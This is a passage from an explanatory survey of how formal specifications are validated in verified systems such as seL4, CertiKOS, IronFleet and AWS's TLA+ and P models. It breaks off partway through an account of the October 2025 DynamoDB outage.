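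By 2020, nobody ran the prototype any more, and the project kept it mainly to generate the executable specification (Brecknell 2020, *Adapting to demand*). Brecknell wanted to get rid of it eventually and let the abstract and executable specifications share more text. This would save labour but weaken the first refinement proof as a check, since people had found many early mistakes because they wrote the two specifications separately and the two didn't match.

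The abstract specification already imports several basic definitions from the Haskell side, as Zhang, a doctoral student at Nanjing University, pointed out on the developers' mailing list in May 2026 (*shared-types design choice*). Zhang was concerned that any edit to the Haskell forces a rebuild of the abstract specification and its proofs. A mistake in one of the shared definitions could also affect both levels in the same way, and the first proof would not expose it. The C proof can still catch some of these mistakes. According to the log of seL4's specification repository, a wrong constant in the model of a newer ARM interrupt controller broke the C proof in July 2025, and Klein corrected it.

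The specification still changes with the kernel. For example, developers added a new kind of capability to the abstract specification, the Haskell source and the executable specification on the same day. Changes like this can take a lot of work to verify. In the original project, the team designed and built one simple new system call in a day and repaired the proof in less than a week. Adding single-use capabilities for answering messages affected less than 5% of the code, but re-verification took about a person-year because the change broke assumptions throughout the kernel.

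Under a rule in the seL4 Foundation's minutes (2020), a code change can enter the main version only if it does not affect the proofs or someone updates them at the same time. *The RFC Process* (seL4 Foundation) also requires anyone who wants to add a kernel feature, operation or type of object to publish a proposal for public comment.

A steering committee of kernel developers, proof engineers and technical leaders then discusses the proposal. In December 2025 the committee asked for a rewrite of one proposal, about changing a program's view of memory, to state clearly what the kernel should allow and forbid. Klein was then to estimate how much work verification would take. This is validation in the ordinary sense, since people argue in prose about what they want before anyone formalises it. The process is open to outsiders, but the seL4 Foundation's *Technical Steering Committee* page lists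 several members who also wrote the 2009 paper, including Klein, Elphinstone and Gernot Heiser.

People who write verified programs for seL4 are now testing the specification in another way. *Splitting the seL4 Specification* (Sewell, 2025) gives the example of a program Y that asks to receive a message when none is available. The kernel marks Y as waiting and runs something else. When a program X later sends a message, the kernel copies it to Y while handling X's request. The abstract specification treats each entry into the kernel as one step, so Y's request ends with Y still waiting, and the message arrives during X's step. But verifying Y requires a rule for the whole receive operation that states what is true before Y asks and what is true once it has the message.

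Sewell knew of no verification of even a simple exchange like this. Rob Sison, in a companion talk, described seL4 as proved correct "in some senses, but not others needed". Sewell's remedy is to divide each kernel entry into smaller steps, sometimes more than ten, and assign each step to the program it concerns. By September 2025 Sewell had proved that the steps add up to the original specification, but the proof had since broken. Work on deriving a specification for individual programs had not begun.

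## CertiKOS: a specification for every layer

The seL4 team described their whole kernel at once, first abstractly and then in more detail. A group at Yale University instead divided the code of its CertiKOS kernels into dozens of thin layers and wrote a specification for each one. As a result, most of the specifications have verified code directly above that depends on them. The evidence again comes mainly from the builders, although a conference committee reviewed the code and proofs behind the 2015 paper.

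### What a layer is

Gu and colleagues define a layer interface as an abstract state and a set of operations. Each operation has a specification of what it returns and how it changes the state. For code written on top of it, the interface acts as a machine whose instructions include those operations.

The central claim of each proof has this form:

L₁ ⊢R M : L₂

It means that the module M, running on the lower interface L₁, implements the higher interface L₂. R is the relation that matches states of the lower interface to states of the higher one. The claim leads to a guarantee for every program P that runs on L₂ without a fault:

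(P with M, running on L₁) refines (P running on L₂)

So a programmer can use L₂ to work out what P does and rely on the answer when P runs with the real code. The guarantee doesn't cover programs that misuse the interface. In one specification of the kernel's thread queues, for example, removing a thread from an empty queue is a fault, so any code that removes a thread needs a proof that the queue isn't empty.

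Claims about successive layers can be combined. If M implements L₂ on L₁, and N implements L₃ on L₂, then M and N together implement L₃ on L₁. Two modules can also sit side by side, but only if they share the same view of the state. Otherwise one module might treat some memory as an orderly list while the other changed the list's links directly and broke it. In CertiKOS, the second module has to go either below the first or above it, where it can use only the list operations.

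### Allocating a page of memory

The kernel allocates memory in pages of 4,096 bytes. Gu and colleagues show a simplified allocator that uses a C array of about a million entries to record which pages are in use.

The first layer above the array offers one operation that reports whether a page is in use and another that changes its entry. The C code for these is trivial. Most of the work is proving that a mathematical table in the specification always agrees with the array in memory. The new interface removes permission to access the array directly, so code in higher layers can reach the table only through the two operations.

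The next layer adds an operation called palloc, which finds a free page. Its C code loops through the entries until it reaches a free one. The specification has no loop. It requires palloc to return the lowest-numbered free page and the table to show that page as in use afterwards. If pages 0, 1 and 3 are in use, palloc must return 2. The proof about the loop uses only the specifications of the two simpler operations, not the array.

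The page-fault handler is many layers further up and runs when a program uses an address that has no memory assigned to it. The handler gets a page through palloc and enters it in the program's page table, which translates the program's virtual addresses into physical ones. The proof at this layer no longer involves the array or the loop.

The team added layers where one step would have been too hard. For the thread queues, a first specification describes the links between records, following the C code almost line by line, and the specification above it treats each queue as a plain list.

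### Deep specifications

Gu and colleagues call a specification deep if any two implementations of it behave the same with every program that could use them. The specification of palloc is deep because it fully determines palloc's behavior. The abstract specification of seL4 isn't deep, since two kernels that refine it could run threads in different orders. A specification that constrains only the runs that finish isn't deep either, because one implementation could return a result where another loops forever.

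This matters for trust because a person who knows the interface doesn't need to read the code underneath it. Engineers can also replace that code without rechecking the programs that use it.

The drawback is that the specification has to settle details that few people care about. An allocator that searched from the highest page down would be just as useful to most programs, but it would not implement palloc. The 2015 work covers only deterministic specifications, which allow one result for each call once the inputs from outside are fixed. This makes the proofs easier. The team only has to show that the code can do what the specification does, because the machine is also deterministic and so the code can't do anything else.

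However, a deep specification may completely describe behaviour that nobody wants, so people still have to validate it.

### What the layers cost

The most realistic CertiKOS kernel of 2015 had 37 layers and about 3,000 lines of C and assembly, and it could run Linux as a guest. Gu and colleagues report that it took less than one person-year, but their itemised figures add up to 13 person-months, or 11 without the work on linking and code extraction. Either total is a small fraction of what seL4 took, and they suggest that seL4's undivided specifications may explain the difference. That is plausible, but the CertiKOS kernel was also about a third of seL4's size, came years later and built on CompCert, an existing verified C compiler.

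The variants of the kernel are better evidence for layering, because the same team built them with the same tools. The team added support for guest operating systems in 1.5 person-months, using nine new layers in the middle of the stack. They made a version for embedded devices in half a person-month by removing features, including the top 12 layers. The operations this left at the top needed no new specifications, because they already had specifications that the proofs of the larger kernels used.

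### Several processors at once

*CertiKOS* (Gu, Shao and colleagues, 2016) extended the method to mC2, a kernel that runs on several processors at once. Another processor can act between almost any two steps, so describing one processor's state is not enough. The specifications therefore include a log of shared events and define the current state as the result of replaying it. If the log records that one processor put 2 into an empty queue and another then added 3 and 5, the next removal must return 2.

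To verify the code on one processor, the team treats the others as an unknown source of events that meets certain conditions, for instance that a lock's holder releases it within a limited number of steps. They then prove that each processor meets these conditions.

A later version of the paper, *Building Certified Concurrent OS Kernels* (2019), reports that the kernel has 6,500 lines and that concurrency took about two person-years of work. The final theorem depends on 450 lines that specify the system calls and 943 lines that describe the hardware. Another 5,249 lines specify functions inside the kernel. A mistake in those lines may block a proof or waste months of work, but it can't make the final theorem false, because the theorem mentions only the top and bottom interfaces.

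The proof exposed a bug in a lock that had passed all the team's tests. The lock works like a numbered queue in a shop, where each processor takes a ticket and waits its turn. In the first version of the code, a processor waited while the number being served was lower than its own. After about four billion tickets, the numbers wrap round to zero. A processor with ticket 0 would not wait, because no number is lower than zero, and it could enter while another processor still held the lock. The proof failed because the specification allows only one processor to hold the lock at a time.

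The team also had to prove that system calls eventually return. They found that a queue algorithm from a widely used operating-systems textbook could leave a thread asleep forever, and they corrected it. Both bugs violated requirements that were easy to state and that hardly anyone would dispute.

### Specifications with users on both sides

Researchers at Yale, Princeton, MIT and the University of Pennsylvania then made the idea the basis of a larger project, DeepSpec. Appel, Beringer and colleagues (2017), in *Position paper*, use "deep specification" more broadly than the 2015 definition, for specifications that are formal, rich, live and two-sided. A workshop description from SPLASH (2016), a programming conference, explains the terms:

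- Formal means that the specification uses a mathematical notation with a clear meaning, so that tools can process it.
- Rich means that it describes complex behaviour in detail.
- Live means that machine-checked proofs or random tests connect it directly to the source code.
- Two-sided means that it has connections both to implementations and to clients, the programs that rely on it.

A specification can meet the first three criteria and still be poor. Suppose palloc's specification said only that it returns some valid page number. An allocator that always returned page 2 could be proved correct against it. But the page-fault handler calls palloc, and its proof depends on getting a page that no other program is using. That proof would fail, and the failure would point to the missing condition.

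*The Science of Deep Specification* (Pierce, 2019) gives an example from seL4, whose team had to remove unwanted nondeterminism from the kernel's specification to prove that parts of a system cannot interfere with one another. The original specification had been good enough for proving the code correct, and its weakness showed only when someone tried to build on it.

The project drew the same lesson from CompCert, whose correctness proof relies on a formal description of C. DeepSpec (2016) recommends exercising such a description from both sides, as CertiKOS does for C. The compiler has to implement the description correctly, and the kernel's proofs have to be able to use it.

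Because CertiKOS is built in layers, its proofs check each inner interface in two ways. The proof of the code below tests whether the interface specifies more than the code provides, and the proof of the layer above tests whether it specifies enough for that layer. The topmost interface is the invented specification that users depend on, but it gets only the first check because nothing in the kernel runs on top of it. It gets a verified client only if someone proves something further about it.

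### Secrecy between processes

Costanzo, Shao and Gu supplied such a client in *End-to-End Verification of Information-Flow Security for C and Assembly Programs* (2016). They set out to prove that information could not leak between processes running on the basic version of the kernel.

They began by listing what a process may observe. The list includes its own output, the contents of its virtual addresses, its remaining memory quota, the number of its child processes, and the processor's registers while it is running. It leaves out physical addresses. Write O(s) for everything on the list when the kernel is in state s. The proof has to show that for any two states s and t, and the states s′ and t′ that follow them,

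if O(s) = O(t), then O(s′) = O(t′)

If two states look the same to a process, they still look the same to it one step later, so other processes' secrets never affect what it sees.

The topmost interface did not have this property. While another process is running, two states that look the same to the observer may be about to execute different instructions, and control may return sooner from one than from the other. The team therefore added another specification above that interface, in which a process that gives up the processor gets it back in a single step, as if no other process had run.

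The proof then exposed two leaks. The more serious one came from how the kernel numbered new processes. It gave each one the lowest unused number and returned that number to the parent. Suppose Alice's process creates a child and gets number 5, lets others run, then creates another child and gets 9. If no numbers have become free in the meantime, Alice now knows that other processes created three children. Two programs could use this to send each other messages. The team fixed the leak by limiting each process to a fixed maximum of m children and giving child number c + 1 of process i the number i × m + c + 1. If m is 3, process 2's children can only be numbered 7, 8 and 9, and process 3's can only be numbered 10, 11 and 12.

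The other leak involved CR2, a register that holds the address that caused the latest page fault. The kernel did not clear it when switching processes, so the next process might have learned something about that address by calling the page-fault handler directly. One extra line of assembly fixed this. The 2009 seL4 proof assumed that seL4's assembly code was correct, so it could not have revealed a mistake of this kind.

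Both leaks were in the topmost specification as well as the code, and the kernel had already been proved functionally correct. In seL4, a leak could go undetected because the loose specification left a choice open. The CertiKOS specification was deterministic and fixed the number each new process would get, so code that followed it exactly leaked information. Removing nondeterminism made such leaks possible to find, but someone still had to state the security property and try to prove it.

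The proof also needed four facts about the kernel that the team had not proved before. One is that the page tables never use the same physical page twice. If two of a process's virtual addresses shared a page in one state but not in another, the states could look identical until the process wrote to one of those addresses. Another is that the processes' total unused quota never exceeds the number of free pages. A process with quota left can therefore always get a page, so it cannot learn from a refusal how much memory other processes are using.

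Palloc's choice of the lowest free page proved harmless here. That choice depends on what other processes have done, and the page's physical address passes through a register while the handler runs, but the handler overwrites the register before the process can read it.

The result has significant limits. The team switched off communication between processes, which most real systems need. Their hardware model also leaves out an instruction that reads the processor's clock, which a program could use to find out how long others had been running. Finally, they assume that user programs never do anything the model leaves undefined, which they call a heavyweight assumption for arbitrary code.

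These gaps qualify Gu and colleagues' 2019 claim that nobody needs to look at the kernel's code again because any property of it can be proved from the topmost specification. The claim holds for properties the hardware model can express, which excludes timing. The blogger egdaylight, responding to the DeepSpec position paper, argues that full verification of hardware and software is impossible even in principle, though verification is useful in practice. Costanzo and colleagues concede much of this when they write that every verification effort reaches a level where people have to trust something.

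They also say that people must trust the list of what each process may observe. This list has replaced the topmost specification as the document with no verified client. But it is much easier to judge, because it has only eight entries and most are obvious.

### Later uses of the method

Application programs can also be clients of the topmost interface. Pierce describes a plan to run a verified web server on CertiKOS and prove one theorem that connects everything from the web protocol down to the processor design. By 2019 the DeepSpec group had verified a much simpler server, which stores one message and swaps it for the next one it receives. Researchers later connected the tool they used for C programs to CertiKOS, so that a program's proof can rely on the kernel's specifications of its system calls. Each such proof tests only the calls that the program makes.

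Other researchers applied the approach to software already in use. An abstract listed by CPS-VO, a research portal, describes a proof about KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The researchers made modest changes to the existing code, proved secrecy for the top layer's specification and showed that the result also held for the implementation. The project therefore used its topmost specification in a proof of its own, whereas the topmost CertiKOS specification had no such use until the 2016 secrecy proof. A later team used Coq to verify a prototype of the firmware that protects virtual machines on Arm processors.

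Writing dozens of specifications by hand is slow, and some later work automates part of it. *DeepSEA* presents a language whose compiler turns one program into C code, a low-level specification and a proof that the two match. This saves work, but the low-level specification can't reveal a mistake in the program, because the compiler derives it from that program. People still have to write the more abstract specifications above it and prove that they fit.

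## Ironclad and IronFleet: specifications short enough to read

Researchers first seriously checked the topmost CertiKOS specification when they tried to prove secrecy from it. Most people who depend on a system will never attempt such a proof, but some might read a short document. In two projects, Ironclad in 2014 and IronFleet in 2015, a group at Microsoft Research therefore tried to make each specification short and simple enough for a sceptic to study and decide whether it described the right system. The project's web page, Microsoft's *Ironclad* (2014), links to the specifications, code and proofs of both projects, so people outside the company can read them.

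### Ironclad's rules for writing specifications

An Ironclad app runs on a remote machine, and its proof covers every instruction that the machine executes. Hawblitzel and colleagues describe four of these apps in the Ironclad paper, including a notary that puts documents in a provable order. The specification for the four apps is 3,546 lines long. That is not much shorter than seL4's abstract specification, but it also has to describe hardware because the proof covers machine instructions. The team followed three rules to keep the specification trustworthy.

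They wrote each specification before the code. A specification written afterwards is likely to describe what the code does, mistakes included, and the proof will then succeed. Suppose a notary should give every document a higher number than the last, but its counter wraps round to zero after reaching its maximum. A specification copied from the code might describe the wrapping as intended. One written beforehand would probably require only that each number exceed the previous one, and the proof would fail at the wrap. Writing the specification first partly answers De Millo and colleagues' complaint that the specification and program are not independent, but a team can still edit the specification once the proof is under way, as the seL4 team did.

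They also specified only the features they used. Ironclad depends on a security chip that helps a remote user confirm which software a machine is running. The chip's manual runs to hundreds of pages, but the team's specification of it takes 296 lines. Leaving out a command is usually safe, because nobody can prove anything about code that uses a command with no specification. Leaving out something the hardware does on its own is less safe, because the proof would then be about a machine that behaves differently from the real one. A reviewer can check the chip's specification against its manual, but no manual describes what the notary should do.

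The last rule required someone other than the writer to review each specification. A second reader can catch slips that the writer has stopped noticing. If a passage confuses that reader, it would probably confuse a sceptic too.

### The lock example

IronFleet applied the same strategy to distributed systems, in which several machines cooperate over a network. Hawblitzel and colleagues explain their format with a toy lock service. The machines, called hosts, pass a single lock among themselves, and only the host that holds it may do certain things, such as write to a shared file. The specification's state is a list called the history. The first host in the list held the lock in epoch 0, the next in epoch 1, and so on.

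Three conditions make up the specification:

- SpecInit describes the acceptable starting states. The history must contain exactly one entry, and that entry must be a valid host.
- SpecNext describes the acceptable steps. The new history must be the old one with one valid host added at the end.
- SpecRelation connects the list to the real machines. If a host has ever sent a message announcing that it holds the lock in epoch n, that host must be the entry for epoch n.

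Suppose the hosts are A, B and C, and A starts with the lock. The history is [A], and it might become [A, B] and then [A, B, A]. B may announce that it holds the lock in epoch 1. If C announced the same thing, the entry for epoch 1 would have to be both B and C, which is impossible, so no implementation that passes the proof can send both messages. The current holder is the last entry in the list, so the lock never has two holders at once. A reader can work this out without knowing how the hosts pass the lock or what happens when the network loses a packet.

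SpecRelation refers only to messages because Hawblitzel and colleagues wanted specifications to constrain only what outsiders can see. A middle layer describes how the hosts behave. For example, a host with the lock can give it up and send a transfer message. The proof uses the invariant that either exactly one host has the lock or exactly one transfer message is carrying it. Dafny checks the middle layer and the proof, so a sceptic doesn't have to read them.

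However, the conclusion about two holders is true partly because of how the specification defines holding. The specification doesn't model releasing the lock. SpecNext lets any host become the next holder at any time, so B could announce epoch 1 while A was still writing to the file, and the implementation would still satisfy the specification. A could also repeat its announcement for epoch 0 after B had taken over. Anyone using this lock to protect a file would therefore have to compare epoch numbers and reject requests from older epochs. The middle layer does make A give up the lock first, but the sceptic was supposed to be able to ignore that layer. The example is a toy and may not have been meant to protect anything, but it shows that a specification of about ten lines can omit something many users of a lock would expect.

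The three conditions also allow A to keep the lock forever. The paper rules this out with a separate liveness property, which requires that for every host and every moment, there is a later moment when that host holds the lock.

### How much there is to read

IronFleet's two real systems are IronKV, the key-value store described earlier, and IronRSL, which runs copies of an application on several machines so that the application keeps working if some of them fail. IronRSL's specification requires linearizability, which here means that clients get the same answers they would get from one machine handling one request at a time. If a counter is at 0 and two clients each ask to add 1, one client must get the answer 1 and the other 2, whichever machines handle the requests.

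Hawblitzel and colleagues report these sizes, in lines:

| | IronRSL | IronKV |
|---|---|---|
| High-level specification | 85 | 34 |
| Executable code | 2,941 | 1,340 |
| Proof | 19,985 | 9,754 |

The systems also share 833 lines of executable code and 9,514 lines of proof. Each high-level specification is less than 3% as long as its system's own code, a far smaller share than in seL4. Hawblitzel and colleagues say this makes the two specifications easy to inspect.

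But the same paper counts 1,400 lines of specification in total, and the two high-level specifications account for only 119 of them. The rest consists of 591 lines describing the network and other services outside Dafny, 265 about liveness, 208 defining the logic used to state it, 134 for shared libraries, and 83 connecting the pieces. Someone who cared only about whether IronKV could give wrong answers could skip the parts about liveness and IronRSL, but might still have about 800 lines to read, which is manageable for an expert but much more work than reading 34.

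### What else has to be right

Besides the tools, Windows and the hardware, IronFleet's guarantee depends on the main loop, which sets up a host once and then makes it take one step after another forever. The theorem assumes that hosts run this loop, so it does not cover a machine that crashes, loses its memory and starts again from scratch. Hawblitzel and colleagues list recovery after a crash among the features they had not built. IronKV's 34-line specification describes a table that never loses an entry and does not mention restarts.

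Dafny had no built-in support for networks, so the team wrote a specification of how to send and receive packets and assumed that Windows follows it. They allowed the network to delay, lose or duplicate packets, but assumed that it doesn't alter them and that sender addresses are genuine. The lock specification depends on genuine addresses, because an attacker who could forge B's address could announce that B held the lock. The paper notes that these assumptions are easy to enforce inside a datacentre or a private network.

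In 2015 the guarantee also depended on a short argument on paper. The proofs treat each host's step as if it happened all at once, but real hosts' steps overlap. Suppose A receives a packet, B receives a packet, and then A sends a reply. A's reply can't depend on what B has just received, because hosts learn about one another only through packets, so the result would be the same if A had replied before B received anything. Repeated swaps like this can turn any real run into one where each host finishes its step before another begins. This works only if, within a step, a host does all its receiving before any of its sending, with at most one reading of the clock in between. Dafny checked that the code obeyed this rule, but people had to check that the rule was sufficient. According to MIT lecture notes on IronFleet, someone later proved that in Dafny too, so the guarantee no longer depends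 on the paper argument.

Liveness requires many more assumptions. IronRSL's theorem says that a client who keeps sending a request to every replica (each machine running a copy) eventually gets a reply. It assumes that there is a group of replicas, large enough to make decisions, for which all of the following are true:

- Each replica eventually runs at least F steps per unit of time and never runs out of memory.
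- Messages among these replicas and the client eventually arrive within some fixed delay.
- No replica eventually receives more than B packets in any period of 10B/F + 1 time units.
- Their clocks are never wrong by more than a fixed amount.
- None of them stops because a counter has reached its safety limit.

The software doesn't need to know these values in advance. Under the condition on packets, if F is 1,000 steps per second and B is 200, a replica may receive at most 200 packets in 3 seconds. For any B, the average rate must stay below one packet per ten steps. This fits the design, in which each replica rotates through ten kinds of action.

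Some of these assumptions are about IronRSL itself. Whether a replica runs out of memory or takes too long on a step depends partly on its code, and the team left proofs about this for future work. IronKV's liveness theorem needs fewer assumptions but doesn't guarantee that a client ever gets an answer.

### Should a sceptic trust the specification more than the code?

The seL4 team's argument that whole classes of bugs can't occur in an abstract specification is even stronger for IronKV, whose specification is a single table with no lost packets, number overflows or overlapping steps. Hawblitzel and colleagues also report that both systems worked the first time they ran them, apart from unverified parts such as the client program. This gives the specifications some further support, because someone would probably have noticed if they had been badly wrong about ordinary requests. It is much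 weaker evidence about rare situations, such as the duplicate requests that auditors later found IronFleet's specification had not dealt with properly.

But being more trustworthy than unverified code is a low standard. After a proof, the number of mistakes left in the specification matters most, and a low line count doesn't show how many there are. The specification may even be short because its writer forgot something.

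Manos Kapritsos, who worked on IronFleet, later co-wrote a paper with Goldweber and others, who call relying on inspection alone "not practical". They found ten specification bugs in six other verified systems, including one in a file server called daisy-nfsd. The four-line specification of its operation for looking up a file's attributes allows a server that always returns an error. The server's developers already knew about this weakness, but told Goldweber and colleagues that it was subtle.

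QBFT, another of the six systems, is a protocol that lets machines agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious. Its specification had three bugs, none of them in the short safety property that a sceptic would be most likely to read. One wrongly prevented attackers from reusing signatures they had seen in certain messages, and another let them forge signatures from honest machines. This suggests that a sceptic reading IronFleet should spend at least as much time on the 591 lines about its surroundings as on the specifications of its two systems.

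Review by colleagues is still worthwhile, but a team's report that it reviewed its specification doesn't show how many mistakes are left. A long list of corrections might mean that the reviewers were thorough or that the first draft was poor. Two reviewers working separately would give a rough estimate. If one found six mistakes, the other found five, and three were the same, the second reviewer caught half of the mistakes the first one found, which suggests that there are about ten mistakes and that both reviewers missed two. But this assumes that the reviewers don't share blind spots, and people who designed a system together probably do. If none of them has thought about what happens when a host restarts, they can all read the specification carefully and agree that it is complete.

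## Design models at Amazon Web Services

Engineers at AWS list the events that can happen and have a model checker try them in every order. This can reveal problems that everyone reviewing the specification might overlook, such as a machine restarting at a bad moment. The engineers check the design this way but do not prove anything about the code.

### Writing a model

The invented example below is a TLA+ model for storing one piece of a client's data on several servers. The variable `copies` is the set of servers that hold the data, `confirmed` records whether the system has sent the client confirmation that the data is safe, and `failures` counts failed disks.

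```
Init == copies = {} /\ confirmed = FALSE /\ failures = 0

Store(s) == /\ copies' = copies \union {s}
            /\ UNCHANGED <<confirmed, failures>>

Confirm  == /\ copies /= {}
            /\ confirmed' = TRUE
            /\ UNCHANGED <<copies, failures>>

Fail(s)  == /\ failures = 0
            /\ failures' = 1
            /\ copies' = copies \ {s}
            /\ UNCHANGED confirmed

Next == Confirm \/ \E s \in Servers : Store(s) \/ Fail(s)

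NoLoss == confirmed => copies /= {}
```

The symbol `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", `\E` means "for some", and `/=` means "is not equal to". A prime marks a variable's value after the step. `Confirm` can happen whenever at least one server has a copy, and it changes only `confirmed`. `Next` lists everything that can happen, in no particular order. `NoLoss` is the desired property that if the system has confirmed the data, some server still has it.

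With three servers there are eight possible sets of copies and two values for each of the other variables, so the model has at most 32 states. Starting from `Init`, the model checker TLC soon finds a violation of `NoLoss` in which server 1 stores the data, the system confirms it, and server 1's disk fails. If the engineer makes `Confirm` wait for two copies, TLC finds no violation. This result depends on which failures the engineer allows. If two disks can fail, TLC finds a new violation that takes five steps.

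### What the engineers modelled

Newcombe and colleagues report that by 2014 seven AWS teams had used TLA+ on a total of ten large systems. They describe six models in detail, some written in PlusCal, a language that looks more like ordinary code and translates automatically into TLA+.

| Service | Part modelled | Lines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 (file storage) | Low-level network algorithm | 804 | 2 bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
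| S3 | Moving data in the background | 645 | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939 | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102 | 3 bugs |
| Internal lock manager | Data structure shared without locks | 223 | More confidence, but missed a liveness bug |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318 | 1 bug; confirmed that an optimisation was safe |

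The longest failure that Amazon's engineers report is a sequence of 35 steps that loses data in DynamoDB. Tim Rath, who designed the database's replication, learned TLA+ and wrote the model in a couple of weeks, then ran the TLC model checker on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found the bug, which had already survived design reviews, code reviews and extensive testing.

One S3 algorithm had a subtle bug that engineers had found only after months of testing. Bogdan Munteanu spent two weeks learning TLA+ and writing a model, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. The team had designed and reviewed a fix, but when Munteanu added it to the model, TLC showed that the problem could still occur through a different sequence of steps. A stronger fix passed TLC's checks.

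In another case, Michael Deardeuff and Chris Newcombe independently modelled the same algorithm in very different styles, and both models exposed the same critical bug. Comparing independent models is a useful way to check whether the result depends on one person's choices, but this is only one case.

In the 2015 version, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*, the engineers say that formal methods find design bugs that no other technique they know of can find. They had no comparison group, and they chose which cases to describe. But several of the bugs had already got past careful reviewers, which makes the claim fairly believable for bugs of this kind.

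### Deciding what must go right

Newcombe and colleagues observe that engineers usually design the normal case first and then ask what might go wrong. They rely on experience to think of failures and almost always stop well before covering the rare combinations. Engineers who used TLA+ instead started by asking what needs to go right.

The engineers first wrote down the properties they wanted the design to have, such as that every request eventually gets a response. Next they stated their assumptions about its environment, such as that a process keeps its memory until it restarts. Then they described the events the design must survive, including network faults, disk errors, crashes, the loss of a whole datacentre, and actions by human operators.

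In *Getting into formal specification, and getting my team into it too*, Brooker gives an example from EBS. Part of the service compared customers' requests, such as deleting a disk, with what storage servers and other machines reported, and worked out how to reconcile them. The code would work for months, then fail in many ways at once after a network fault. The team spent a day drawing the intended states and transitions on a whiteboard, which removed many bugs. Brooker still wanted to know whether the transitions would always lead to the state the customer had requested, and looked for a tool that could check this.

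In these projects the properties are the top-level specification, and the rest of the model is a design that TLC checks against them. The engineers invented the properties, but most describe behaviour that customers would expect from any storage service. A property like `NoLoss` is much easier to review than seL4's abstract specification. The main danger is leaving a property out. The team that modelled the lock manager's data structure missed the liveness bug because they had not used TLC to check liveness.

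### What the method does not cover

Newcombe and colleagues say that their models cannot predict some gradual collapses in performance. For example, a server might pause briefly to reclaim unused memory. Its clients time out and retry, which adds to the load, slows the server further and causes more clients to retry. Every request may eventually get an answer, so the system satisfies its liveness property, but it is effectively down for customers.

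An engineer could add a maximum response time to the model, but a strict limit would be unrealistic because the underlying disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee timing, and AWS accepts very short slowdowns. In 2014 the engineers knew of no practical way to predict a performance collapse from a model. Brooker and Desai report that AWS now studies these failures with simulations, some of which reuse TLA+ and P models to estimate how long requests will take. They describe the tools as still at an early stage.

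The other gap is between the model and the code. Engineers who hear about TLA+ usually ask how anyone knows the code implements the verified design, and Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we don't". They argue the work still helps, because correct code is very unlikely to come from a broken design. Engineers who understand the design better should also make fewer mistakes, and they can turn the model's invariants into checks in the running program.

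### The move to P

The 2014 paper reported that engineers at every level could get useful results from TLA+ within two or three weeks. Brooker and Desai reported that as TLA+ spread, many engineers struggled with it, apparently because it resembles mathematics more than programming. The two reports are compatible, since several of the early users had chosen to learn TLA+, some in their own time.

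AWS therefore turned to P, which it has developed since 2019. Engineers using P describe a system as state machines that send one another messages. Amazon's programmers already build services from small programs that communicate this way, so the style is familiar. Teams working on S3, EBS, DynamoDB and several other services have used P.

One important use of design models was in S3's change to strong consistency, which AWS announced in December 2020. Before the change, a customer who replaced a file and immediately read it back might briefly get the old version. S3 now guarantees that any read that starts after a successful write reflects that write. To provide this guarantee, the team had to make difficult changes to the index that S3 uses to look up files. They modelled the new design in P, removed several bugs before they reached the code, and used the model checker to confirm that some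 risky optimisations were safe. The design was correct if it kept the guarantee, which customers could test for themselves. Brooker and Desai don't give the model's size or list the bugs, so this case is harder to judge than the earlier ones.

In 2023 the P team built PObserve, which checks a system's logs against its P specification. Suppose a log shows that a customer finished writing version 2 of a file at noon, and that a read starting a second later returned version 1. PObserve would report this sequence because the specification does not allow it. The tool works on logs from production as well as from tests, so the specification can still help find mistakes long after the design is finished. It can find only mistakes that have happened and left evidence in the logs. Brooker and Desai do not report how many it has found.

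### When model and code drift apart

Programmers change code every week, and nothing forces them to update the model. Two projects outside Amazon show how much this matters and what a team can do about it.

*Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's experience with a system that keeps tamper-proof records on several machines. Different people had written the model and the code, with different understandings of how the machines reach agreement. The team fixed safety violations that existed only in the model, and the code had bugs that checking the model could not reveal.

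In 2023 they began trace validation. They added 15 log statements to the code so that their tests produced a record of each run. TLC reads the record line by line and searches for a sequence of steps in the model that matches it. If there is none, either the model doesn't match the code or the logging is wrong, and somebody has to find out which.

One difference between the model and the code involved the leader machine, which keeps a number for each of the other machines showing how much of the data that machine has. When a machine refused new data, this number stayed the same in the model but could go down in the code. After the team changed one line of the model to match the code, TLC found a sequence of 34 states that violated one of the main safety properties. A 150-line test confirmed that the real leader could treat data as committed when it wasn't.

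Changing the model to fit the code exposed the bug because the team changed only the description of the design and kept the safety properties as an independent standard. If they had weakened the properties too, they would have learned nothing from the check.

Howard and colleagues found six serious bugs with their combination of methods and fixed them before any customer noticed. Getting most of the traces to match took about two engineer-months, and the checks now run automatically as the code changes. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024), which presents trace validation in general, states that it gives no formal guarantee of correctness, since it covers only recorded runs.

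A model can also follow a published protocol faithfully but be too coarse to show what the code does. In *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification*, Ouyang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied ZooKeeper, a widely used open-source service for coordinating other systems. When a ZooKeeper server starts following a new leader, it records the leader's number and saves the data it has missed. The original protocol requires the server to do both in a single step, and the model represented them that way. The code does them separately to run faster, so a server can crash after recording the new number but before saving the data. TLC could never reach that state in the model.

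The researchers split such steps into smaller ones in the part of the model they wanted to examine. To keep the number of states manageable, they simplified other parts, such as leader election. In one comparison, TLC searched the original model for 24 hours, through more than two billion states, and found no violation. It found one in 11 seconds in a version with the finer steps. The researchers found six severe bugs, including ways to lose data, and the original model could not have exposed five of them. TLC also rejected all four proposed fixes that the researchers tested.

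Ouyang and colleagues check their models in the opposite direction from the Microsoft team, by generating sequences of steps from the model, forcing the real code to follow them, and comparing the results. This lets them confirm each suspected bug in the code, but it can miss code behavior that the model leaves out. They finally changed the protocol so that a server must save the data before it records the new number, and updated the code to match.

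### The outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, customers in AWS's Northern Virginia region lost the ability to connect to DynamoDB for almost three hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for these entries, and three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans. Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checks once that it is newer than the last one applied. The failure then happened in four steps:

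1. One Enactor made this check and then fell far behind, because other Enactors kept blocking its updates.
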